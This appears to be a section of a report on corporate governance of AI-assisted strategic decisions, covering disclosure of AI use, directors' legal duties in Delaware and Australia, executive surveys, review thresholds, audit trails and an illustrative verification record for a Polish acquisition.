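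Disclosing AI use can increase trust when readers already suspect it. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), people who read research abstracts without a disclosure speculated about who or what had written them, and a disclosure ended the speculation and made the text more trustworthy. As more directors use AI, more of them will suspect it in the papers they receive.

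Being trusted less is bad for the person who discloses AI use, but it may be good for the company if the disclosure also makes directors doubt an unchecked AI-written forecast and ask someone to recalculate it.

### What investors and clients want

Investors in Schilke and Reimann's experiment trusted a firm less when it disclosed that it had used AI. Most institutional investors in Workiva's survey already worried about AI errors in company disclosures, and almost half looked for them, so they would presumably find it useful to know which passages AI had written. But the survey question was about accuracy, so it doesn't show how they would react to that disclosure.

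Investors also give companies a reason to publicize their use of AI. FM magazine reports that 40% of investors judged the return on AI investment partly by the percentage of tasks done without human intervention. A company could please these investors by advertising how many tasks AI does alone, but it could also alarm them by disclosing that nobody checked the forecast in its annual report.

Clients who pay for a report can use the contract to require disclosure of AI use, but the terms need to cover each task. The invented references in Deloitte's report for an Australian client came from a different use of AI than the one the client had agreed to.

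The law offers clients and boards limited help in finding out whether AI contributed to a decision. The transparency obligations for text in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act apply to material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so they do not cover a confidential board paper. They also exempt text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

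### How silence misdirects a reviewer

Reviewers look for the mistakes they expect from the author. If a human analyst wrote the analysis, they might check the arithmetic or ask whether the sponsoring executive pushed for an optimistic forecast. They would rarely wonder whether a cited ministry report exists, because few analysts would risk their jobs by inventing one.

Suppose the paper on Poland has 30 footnotes, three of which cite documents that don't exist. A reviewer who thinks the analyst wrote it might open five at random to compare the figures, and would have a 43% chance of opening at least one of the three. If the reviewer knew that AI drafted it, they could first check that every cited document exists, which would take half an hour at a minute per footnote and would find all three.

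Polished writing can also mislead a reviewer who doesn't know that AI contributed. Consistent terms and tidy tables suggest that a human analyst took care, perhaps with the numbers too, but AI produces tidy tables whether or not the numbers are right.

Failing to disclose AI use can also weaken the more expensive checks. A board that doesn't know about it can't insist that the team doing a second analysis use a different model. And if someone later finds that the model relied on old subsidy rules, the company can't identify other papers with the same flaw unless it recorded where it used the model.

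Disclosure of AI use can be lost as analysis is passed along, even if nobody lies. If an analyst has a 70% chance of telling the executive about the AI, and an executive who knows has a 70% chance of telling the board, the directors will hear about it only 49% of the time. Disclosure was lost in a similar way with the 54% figure. Lichtenberg's 2025 article ends with a notice that Fortune used generative AI to help with the first draft and that an editor verified the accuracy of the information. Capgemini's footnote cites the article without mentioning the notice, so Capgemini's readers don't learn that AI helped write the source. In Birmingham, too, nobody had told the chief constable about the use of Copilot.

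A note in the paper would reach the board even if everyone forgot to mention the AI, as long as nobody cut the note when shortening the text.

### From a label to a statement

A note that says only "AI was used" could mean that AI corrected the spelling or that it wrote the whole forecast. Readers tend to assume the latter. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people doubted headlines with an AI label, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed AI had done everything. A bare label can therefore make readers trust an honest analyst less than the facts justify. Once most board papers carry the label, it also won't help leaders decide which to examine first.

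Fortune's notice is better, because readers learn that AI helped with the draft and that an editor checked it. They still don't know what the editor checked the figures against. For the paper on Poland, a useful statement might read:

> AI drafted the demand forecast and the three options from the files in the appendix. It could not read the scanned interviews with distributors. An analyst traced the 20 most important claims to their sources, corrected two and recalculated the growth rate. Nobody has checked the other 80 claims or looked for further options.

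A director who reads this statement can ask about Romania and ask someone to read the interviews before the vote. The analyst can write the statement in a few minutes if the checks are already done, and writing it will make any missing checks obvious.

Focus groups cited in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* wanted more than a bare label when AI was used substantively. But more detail may not protect the discloser's reputation. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one among 40 news readers, and concluded that some disclosures reduce trust while others don't. Directors deciding on an investment might react differently from news readers.

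People who write AI disclosure statements have reasons to keep them vague. In design sessions for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), the 11 participants often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verified it. They were unsure which uses of AI they should disclose. One planned to "keep it high level", and another would mention AI only if its contribution was substantial. Schilke and Reimann warn that if a company makes disclosure compulsory but doesn't enforce it, honest people will be penalised for disclosing their AI use while others avoid the penalty.

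A specific statement is easier to enforce than a label, because a director can spot-check it.

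## Who answers for the decision, and what accountability arrangements do leaders say they need?

Directors and executives answer for a strategic decision whether or not AI helped to prepare it. The law usually lets directors rely on a paper from a competent executive without checking it themselves. It gives much weaker protection to a director who relies on a chatbot's answer that no responsible person has adopted as their own. Many leaders want clearer rules. In Capgemini Research Institute's survey, 67% of executives said that clear governance and accountability rules would help them use AI in decisions, but only 34% of organisations had such rules.

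### What the law expects of directors

The Danish heat pump maker would be subject to Danish law, but the most influential rules are those of the US state of Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in what they honestly believed were the company's interests. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent rulings, explains that a decision doesn't amount to bad faith just because it looks mistaken in hindsight.

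The presumption applies only if directors informed themselves before deciding. The leading case is Smith v. Van Gorkom, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. The board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, spoke for about 20 minutes, and the directors had no written analysis of what the company was worth. The offer was well above the market price, but the court found the directors grossly negligent. According to a Mondaq article about AI in boardrooms, courts have often held directors liable for uninformed decisions rather than wrong ones.

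Today, directors rarely pay damages for carelessness alone. After the Van Gorkom ruling, Delaware let companies protect directors from such damages, and most large companies have done so. The protection doesn't cover bad faith or disloyalty.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees and board committees, and on other people whose expertise they reasonably trust and whom the company chose with care. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), published by Columbia Law School, stresses that the protection covers informed reliance, not "blind reliance". The Trans Union directors failed that test because they asked almost nothing about how Van Gorkom had arrived at the price.

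AI output fits some of these categories better than others. The paper on Poland is an officer's report when an executive presents it, even if AI drafted every line. A sales database that the company maintains with AI could count as a company record. But a chatbot isn't an officer, an employee or a person with professional expertise, so if a director asks one for a verdict on Poland, section 141(e) probably doesn't cover the answer.

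### Reading the accounts in Australia

In ASIC v Healey (2011), the Federal Court of Australia ruled that directors had to read and understand their company's accounts themselves, even though managers had prepared the accounts and auditors had examined them. The companies regulator, ASIC, had sued directors of the property group Centro for approving accounts that wrongly classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Anyone who compared the accounts with what the directors already knew about the debts could have seen the error.

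The Centro ruling did not require directors to verify everything, and the Federal Court made this clearer in 2026 in ASIC v Bekier, a case about how the casino company Star Entertainment handled money laundering and crime risks. *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes the central passage. Directors may rely on management "without verification" unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, of facts that make such reliance unreasonable. However, they can't substitute management's advice for their own examination of an important matter that belongs specifically to the board. A €60 million investment that needs the board's vote looks like such a matter.

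ASIC lost its case against Star's non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the directors were entitled to expect the chief executive and the general counsel to raise serious risks, and neither did. Some of the information was in the board papers, but it was in appendices or was understated. The court disqualified the two executives and ordered them to pay penalties, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

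The directors had also argued that they couldn't reasonably be expected to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. Justice Michael Lee was unsympathetic, because a board can control how much it receives. He suggested that AI might help with the volume if directors used it openly and under a formal policy. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first Australian case to discuss directors' use of AI. The outcome didn't depend on AI, so his remarks on it are guidance and not a binding rule.

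Bell's lecture is also guidance, but it goes through the Australian statute section by section. Directors can delegate their powers only to a person, which excludes software. They can rely on information from employees and professional advisers, but only after independently assessing it. The business judgment rule requires a director to hold a rational belief, based on some reasoning, that the decision serves the company. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation.

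Put together, the rules suggest the following for a director voting on the Polish plant. No court has yet ruled on these exact situations.

| What the director relied on | Delaware | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's paper, partly written by AI | Probably protected, unless the director had reason to doubt it | Probably protected after an independent assessment |
| A law firm's advice, drafted with AI | Probably protected if the company chose the firm with care | Probably protected, but the director may need grounds to trust how the firm uses AI |
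| The director's own chatbot answer | Probably not protected by section 141(e) | Probably not protected, because no person gave the advice |

A firm's reputation may not be enough reason to trust its use of AI. Bell mentions that a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the world's leading law firms, contained AI hallucinations.

Some scholars think directors may eventually have a duty to use AI. Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, argues that courts will increasingly ask whether a board used every AI tool that could have added useful information. Bell thinks expecting boards to search all digital information may be too demanding. A board needs enough reliable information to decide, so one that ignored AI would face little legal risk today if it had good information from elsewhere.

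### Failing to supervise the AI

Directors can also face a claim that they failed to supervise the company, which Delaware lawyers call a Caremark claim after a 1996 case. Shareholders have to show that directors, in bad faith, either set up no reporting system or ignored warnings from the one they had. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a board that monitors the company with AI doesn't have to understand the model's mathematics, but it must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise the system.

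*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim, which alleges a failure of oversight, about AI. Other rulings suggest such a claim would be hard to win. In August, a Delaware judge dismissed oversight claims against Boeing directors and employees. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) report that directors aren't liable if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their oversight duties. Their law firm represented Boeing, but Skadden, another law firm, describes the same deference to directors.

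The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a Delaware board little reason to check AI-generated analysis. A board with a reasonable process could avoid liability and still lose €60 million on a bad forecast. The Krafton case, in which a chief executive followed a plan from ChatGPT, was a contract dispute, so it doesn't change the rules on directors' duties.

### What leaders say would help

Capgemini Research Institute asked executives which systems and processes would help them use AI better in decisions, and which ones their organisations already had:

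| System or process | Would help | Already in place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI built into dashboards and workflows | 72% | 48% | 24 points |
| Clear governance, accountability and compliance rules | 67% | 34% | 33 points |
| A secure "private mode" that keeps no data | 61% | 13% | 48 points |
| Training and dedicated support staff | 57% | 22% | 35 points |
| Systems to validate, explain and review output | 51% | 25% | 26 points |
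| Ways to reduce the risks of AI-influenced decisions | 46% | 16% | 30 points |
| Incentives or requirements to try AI in decisions | 35% | 4% | 31 points |

The private mode makes the largest difference. Without one, an executive working on a secret acquisition has to either avoid AI or paste confidential papers into a public chatbot and probably tell nobody. A private mode lets the executive use AI openly, which matters because colleagues can only check AI work they know about. It doesn't make the output more accurate.

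Systems for validating output came fifth, well behind convenient dashboards, even though 52% of executives in the same survey named an inability to verify AI output as a top concern. Perhaps some of them doubt that another system would solve the problem. Executives may also think first of tools for their daily work, of which board papers are a small part.

The executives probably want accountability rules mainly to know what they are allowed to do, rather than because they worry about accountability. Only 18% ranked a lack of accountability among the top three risks of using AI in strategic decisions, compared with 53% for poor or hallucinated output. Rules written for that purpose could list approved tools without specifying who has to check a particular forecast.

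### Who is in charge of AI?

Boards and executives disagree about who is responsible for AI. Pearl Meyer, which advises on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 directors and executives in February and March 2026. Gerut (2026) reports in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* that 90% of directors placed responsibility with the C-suite and its direct reports. Among C-suite executives, 32% named the C-suite as a group, 22% the level below, 27% individual business leaders and 17% the heads of functions such as finance.

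The disagreement is smaller than the gap between 90% and 32%, because the directors' answer combined the C-suite with the people who report to it, and 54% of the executives chose one of those two groups. Some of the business and functional heads may also report directly to the C-suite or belong to it.

Directors were also more likely than C-suite executives to list clear executive ownership and decision rights among the three most important factors in being ready for AI (45% versus 22%). The executives were more concerned about data quality. Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey, told Gerut that executives worry less about who owns AI because so many of them have something to do with it. That may be a fair description of how companies use AI, but it doesn't identify who checked a particular forecast.

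Pearl Meyer asked 116 people whether it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 34% of C-suite executives said yes, compared with 53% of directors and 57% of managers below the C-suite. If the sample were split equally among directors, chief executives, other C-suite executives and managers, each group would have 29 people. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be about 25 points, so chance could explain these gaps. Even so, two-thirds of the executives closest to the work didn't find it consistently clear who makes the decisions.

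The consulting firm BCG surveyed a larger sample of 351 chief executives and 274 directors for *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026). Both groups thought the executive team should lead on AI, but 47% of chief executives said they led it themselves, and 39% of directors said the chief executive did. Fewer than 10% of either group wanted a chief AI officer to lead AI strategy. However, BCG compared who *should be accountable* with who *actually sets* the decisions, and a chief executive may properly set the strategy while the whole executive team answers for it.

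Gerut's August article cites a survey of 900 chief executives in which 80% of the Americans thought their job was at risk if their AI projects failed. But a chief executive could lose their job over a failed AI project without ever having to explain who checked an AI-written acquisition paper.

All these surveys ask about the company's AI programme, but a company that names only an owner for AI has not made anyone responsible for the decisions that use it or for the checks behind them. At the heat pump company, a technology chief could be responsible for the AI system, while the executive who proposes the Polish plant should be responsible for that decision and its checks.

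### Are companies ready for an audit?

Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% of 950 business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. That 78% would include people who felt fairly confident, not just those who expected to fail, so the result is compatible with Schellman's finding that 74% of AI governance professionals thought they could pass a compliance audit today. Only 13 of Grant Thornton's respondents were chief executives or managing partners.

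In organisations that had fully integrated AI, 74% of leaders were very confident they could pass an audit, compared with 7% where AI was still in a pilot phase. Grant Thornton concludes that the first group is ten times as likely to pass, but its survey measured confidence, not audit results. The firm also describes the two groups as "the same organizations at different stages", though it surveyed different organisations at one time. The gap may instead reflect wealth, since richer companies can spend more on both AI and paperwork.

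Three-quarters of boards had approved major AI investments, according to Grant Thornton, while 48% had set no expectations for governing AI. Grant Thornton also reports that fewer than half had set such expectations, which is consistent with the 48% only if some respondents didn't know. Either way, many boards seem to have approved AI investments before deciding how they expected AI to be governed.

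In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of about 600 directors of American public companies said their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee the company well. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that keeping pace with AI and other new technology is the biggest challenge boards expect to face.

Directors worry more about other AI risks than about unchecked analysis. When PwC asked directors to choose up to three AI risks, 69% chose cybersecurity, data or intellectual property, and 35% chose overreliance on AI output. In *Geopolitical and AI-related risks among top concerns for directors and officers worldwide* (2026), the insurance broker Willis reports that 56% of directors and officers rated AI as a very or extremely important risk, rising to 71% in North America. That question covered AI risks of every kind, so the figures don't separate concern about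 bad forecasts from concern about hackers. Ruiz (2026), in *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026*, adds that many boards lack both AI skills and suitable insurance.

### An owner and a threshold

Companies can turn general responsibility into specific duties in several ways. The evidence for these arrangements is weaker than consulting firms' confident advice suggests, because most of it comes from cases, experiments on related questions and surveys in which leaders rate their own organisations.

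The simplest arrangement is to name an accountable owner for each strategic decision. Before the vote, this person confirms that the right people have made the right checks, and afterwards explains what they did. In the Birmingham police case, the chief constable found out about Copilot only after giving evidence to MPs. A named owner would have had a reason to ask earlier. Shaw and Nave's experiment gives some indirect support for this arrangement, since people rejected wrong AI answers about twice as often when they had money at stake and got immediate feedback.

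Ownership of a decision becomes a formality if the owner is a committee, or if the chief executive owns everything. Someone who signs for 200 decisions a year can't know the analysis behind each one. The owner also needs the power to delay the vote, or their only role is to take the blame if the decision goes wrong.

A review threshold determines which papers get a full review. Capgemini Research Institute recommends more human judgement and governance for strategic decisions, and several stages of review for any decision with a large effect on money or people. This lets reviewers concentrate on the few papers that could do lasting damage. For example, a team with 300 hours a month can review 15 papers if a proper review takes 20 hours. If a low threshold means it receives 60, each gets five hours, only enough to trace about 30 claims. Grant Thornton warns that central review teams become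 bottlenecks in this way without reducing risk.

People also learn to stay below a threshold. With a limit of €10 million, the Polish plant could reach the finance department as seven separate purchases, none of which would get a review. The company should therefore apply the limit to everything it will have to spend if the project goes ahead. It also needs a second test for decisions that cost little but are hard to reverse, such as a ten-year exclusive contract.

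### Records and reviewers

An audit trail records the sources, prompts, model version, reviewer and changes behind an analysis. It helps someone later trace a wrong number to its source and identify other papers that might contain the same error. Companies also have a legal reason to keep one, because Delaware courts look at how directors informed themselves, and a board can show this much more easily with records. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* calls the board record the company's main defense in litigation, but also the plaintiffs' main evidence against it.

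This makes some companies want to keep fewer records. Sharry and colleagues warn that courts and regulators may obtain AI chats just as they obtain emails. Bell notes that Krafton's ChatGPT conversations had no legal privilege and became evidence against the company. He also quotes an advertisement for Gabii, an AI board assistant, which offers to delete meeting transcripts after use. Deleting a transcript under a regular policy can be proper, but deleting the only record of how the board tested a forecast removes evidence that could help the board as well as evidence that could hurt it. Companies need to agree with their lawyers on what to keep before any dispute begins, because deleting records after that looks much worse.

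An audit trail can also be so long that nobody uses it. AICD's *AI and board reporting*, from Australia's institute for company directors, relays Justice Lee's observation that board papers have come to serve officially to inform the board and unofficially to protect the people who wrote them from criticism. Someone who adds 400 pages of prompts to an appendix can later claim to have told the directors everything. A good way to test the trail is to choose one old paper every three months and ask an employee who didn't work on it to find the sources of its five most important figures, which shouldn't take days.

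Independent review means someone outside the project tests the analysis and can report an unwelcome result. Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows the weakness of a review that isn't independent, because the firm's own chief risk officer directed the review of its errors. At the heat pump company, the reviewer could come from internal audit or an outside firm, as long as the executive who wants the plant doesn't choose the reviewer or decide their bonus.

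Reviewers can become too agreeable, especially if they work with the same executives every month, and this can show in their record of approvals. If one paper in ten contains a serious error, the chance that 40 papers in a row contain none is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. So a reviewer who has passed 40 papers without finding a serious error has almost certainly missed one, unless the company's papers are much better than that.

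### Human decisions and directors' chatbots

Some companies are listing the decisions that only people may make. Arab News' *Middle East boards leading UK, US on AI governance plans* (2026) reports that 68% of Saudi directors in Board Intelligence's survey were reviewing which decisions people should lead, and another 26% had already discussed the question at board level. Such a list is useful for decisions a company might automate, such as setting prices or approving small loans. It adds less for acquisitions, because hardly anyone proposes letting AI approve them alone. Only 5% of the organisations in Grant Thornton's survey let AI agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review.

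A human vote can satisfy the list even when AI has effectively decided. Vital, the AI on the Hong Kong investment firm's board, had no vote, but Bell describes how the board agreed not to make an investment unless Vital supported it, which gave the AI something close to a veto. To prevent this, a company should have people write the question, choose which options to study and decide which risks are acceptable, as well as cast the final vote. At the Danish company, someone would have had to consider Romania before the AI produced its three options for Poland.

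Directors' own use of AI is the least regulated part of the process. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed company secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff, mostly at American public companies, and 71% didn't know whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the previous six months. These staff distribute the board papers, so they would be among the first to know if directors were open about it.

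About half of the public companies (51%) had no policy on directors' use of AI for board work. Among all 72 companies that answered, 28% had rules on confidentiality and security, 26% on acceptable tools and 21% on legal matters and records. Only 8%, or about six companies, expected anyone to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy. Most existing policies would therefore stop a director from pasting the Polish paper into a public chatbot, but not from relying on an approved chatbot's wrong summary of it.

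*Most boards have no AI policy. Directors use it anyway*, an advertisement in Fortune from the board software company OnBoard, similarly reports that 63% of boards had no formal policy and 6% had one that they enforced. Among boards with an enforced policy, 88% rated themselves effective, compared with 55% of those with nothing in place. This is poor evidence that a policy makes a board better, because boards that favor rules may also tend to rate themselves more highly.

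A ban would be hard to enforce. Only 6% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey monitored company devices or accounts for unapproved tools, and a director can always use a personal phone. Bell warns that people without a secure, approved tool may turn to unapproved ones. A workable policy would give directors a private tool and require them to tell the chair when they use it to analyse a paper, and to open the source before quoting any of the tool's figures in a meeting. The policy would also apply to managers. Bell suggests that management should tell the board whether it used AI in a paper, how it obtained and verified the output, and whether it considers the result reliable.

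### A one-page record for an acquisition

The heat pump company could also enter Poland by buying a local manufacturer. A verification record for that paper might look like this, with invented names and figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy a Polish heat pump maker for €60 million; board vote on 12 March |
| Accountable owner | Mette Holm, chief executive |
| Independent reviewer | Jonas Lund, internal audit; 22 hours spent |
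| Options people listed before using AI | Build, buy, export, or enter Romania instead; nobody has costed Romania |
| What AI did | Summarised 180 contracts and drafted the forecast; prompts, model version and files are in the deal folder |
| Claim: the target's operating profit was €6.0 million | Finance recalculated it from the audited accounts and got €5.4 million, so the price is 11.1 times profit and not 10 |
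| Claim: the largest customer's contract runs until 2031 | A lawyer in Warsaw read the contract; the date is right, but the customer may leave if the company is sold |
| Claim: the market will grow by 8% a year | Official statistics confirm past growth of 8%; two distributors expect 4–6% |
| Not checked | 57 other claims, and 14 contracts that the AI could not read |
| What would stop the purchase | The largest customer refuses to promise in writing that it will stay |
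| Disagreement | The reviewer wants someone to read the 14 contracts before the vote; the owner does not |

The second contract claim shows why the record needs space for a written sentence as well as a checkbox. A box marked "verified" would have been accurate about the date but hidden the most important fact in the deal. The record also states how many hours the reviewer spent, so that nobody mistakes a quick look for a full investigation.

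The line on disagreement protects the reviewer, because the owner could otherwise persuade them to drop the point without the directors knowing. It also lets the directors decide whether to postpone the vote until someone has read 14 contracts, which might take two days.

The line on unchecked claims also has a legal effect. Star's non-executive directors won partly because nothing had alerted them to a reason to doubt management. A director who has been told that 14 contracts are unread would find it harder to argue that there was no reason to ask. Some managers and directors may therefore prefer a vaguer record, which gives the company a reason to insist on a specific one.

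### Slower decisions and blamed reviewers

Executives may object that review takes too long, and sometimes they will be right. A rival can buy the Polish manufacturer while the Danish board waits for a reviewer. Suppose a two-week delay brings a 5% chance of losing a deal worth €8 million to the company, an average cost of €400,000. If a failed purchase would lose €30 million, the review justifies the delay when it has at least a 1.3% chance of preventing that purchase. That seems likely for a paper in which three checks have already found a lower profit, a contract problem and a doubtful forecast. The same delay would not be justified for a minor decision such as the colour of the brochures, which is why the threshold for review matters.

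A deadline can also be a negotiating tactic. The Trans Union directors had to answer their buyer by the next evening, and this haste was one reason the court found that they should have asked more questions. A board can prepare for real deadlines by agreeing in advance who will review an acquisition and which claims always need a check, such as the target's profit and its largest contracts. The review can then start on the day the opportunity appears.

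Grant Thornton argues that companies with strong governance adopt AI faster. Its survey can't show that governance caused the faster adoption, but governance could plausibly help by reducing the time people spend finding out which tools they may use and who has to approve the result.

The objection about blame is harder to answer. An executive who would once have read a paper carefully may now assume that the reviewer has done it. If the deal fails, the executive can point to the reviewer's signature, even though the reviewer may have had 22 hours to check the paper, no say in the price and no power to stop the vote. Reviewers who expect to be blamed will protect themselves, perhaps by objecting to everything or by recording so many warnings that the directors stop reading them.

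Companies can reduce this problem by specifying who is responsible for what. The reviewer answers only for the claims that the record lists as checked. The owner answers for the choice of claims, the time allowed and the decision to go ahead. If the Polish company's largest customer leaves after the sale, Lund will still have done the job properly, because the warning was on the page. Holm and the directors would have to explain why they bought the company anyway.
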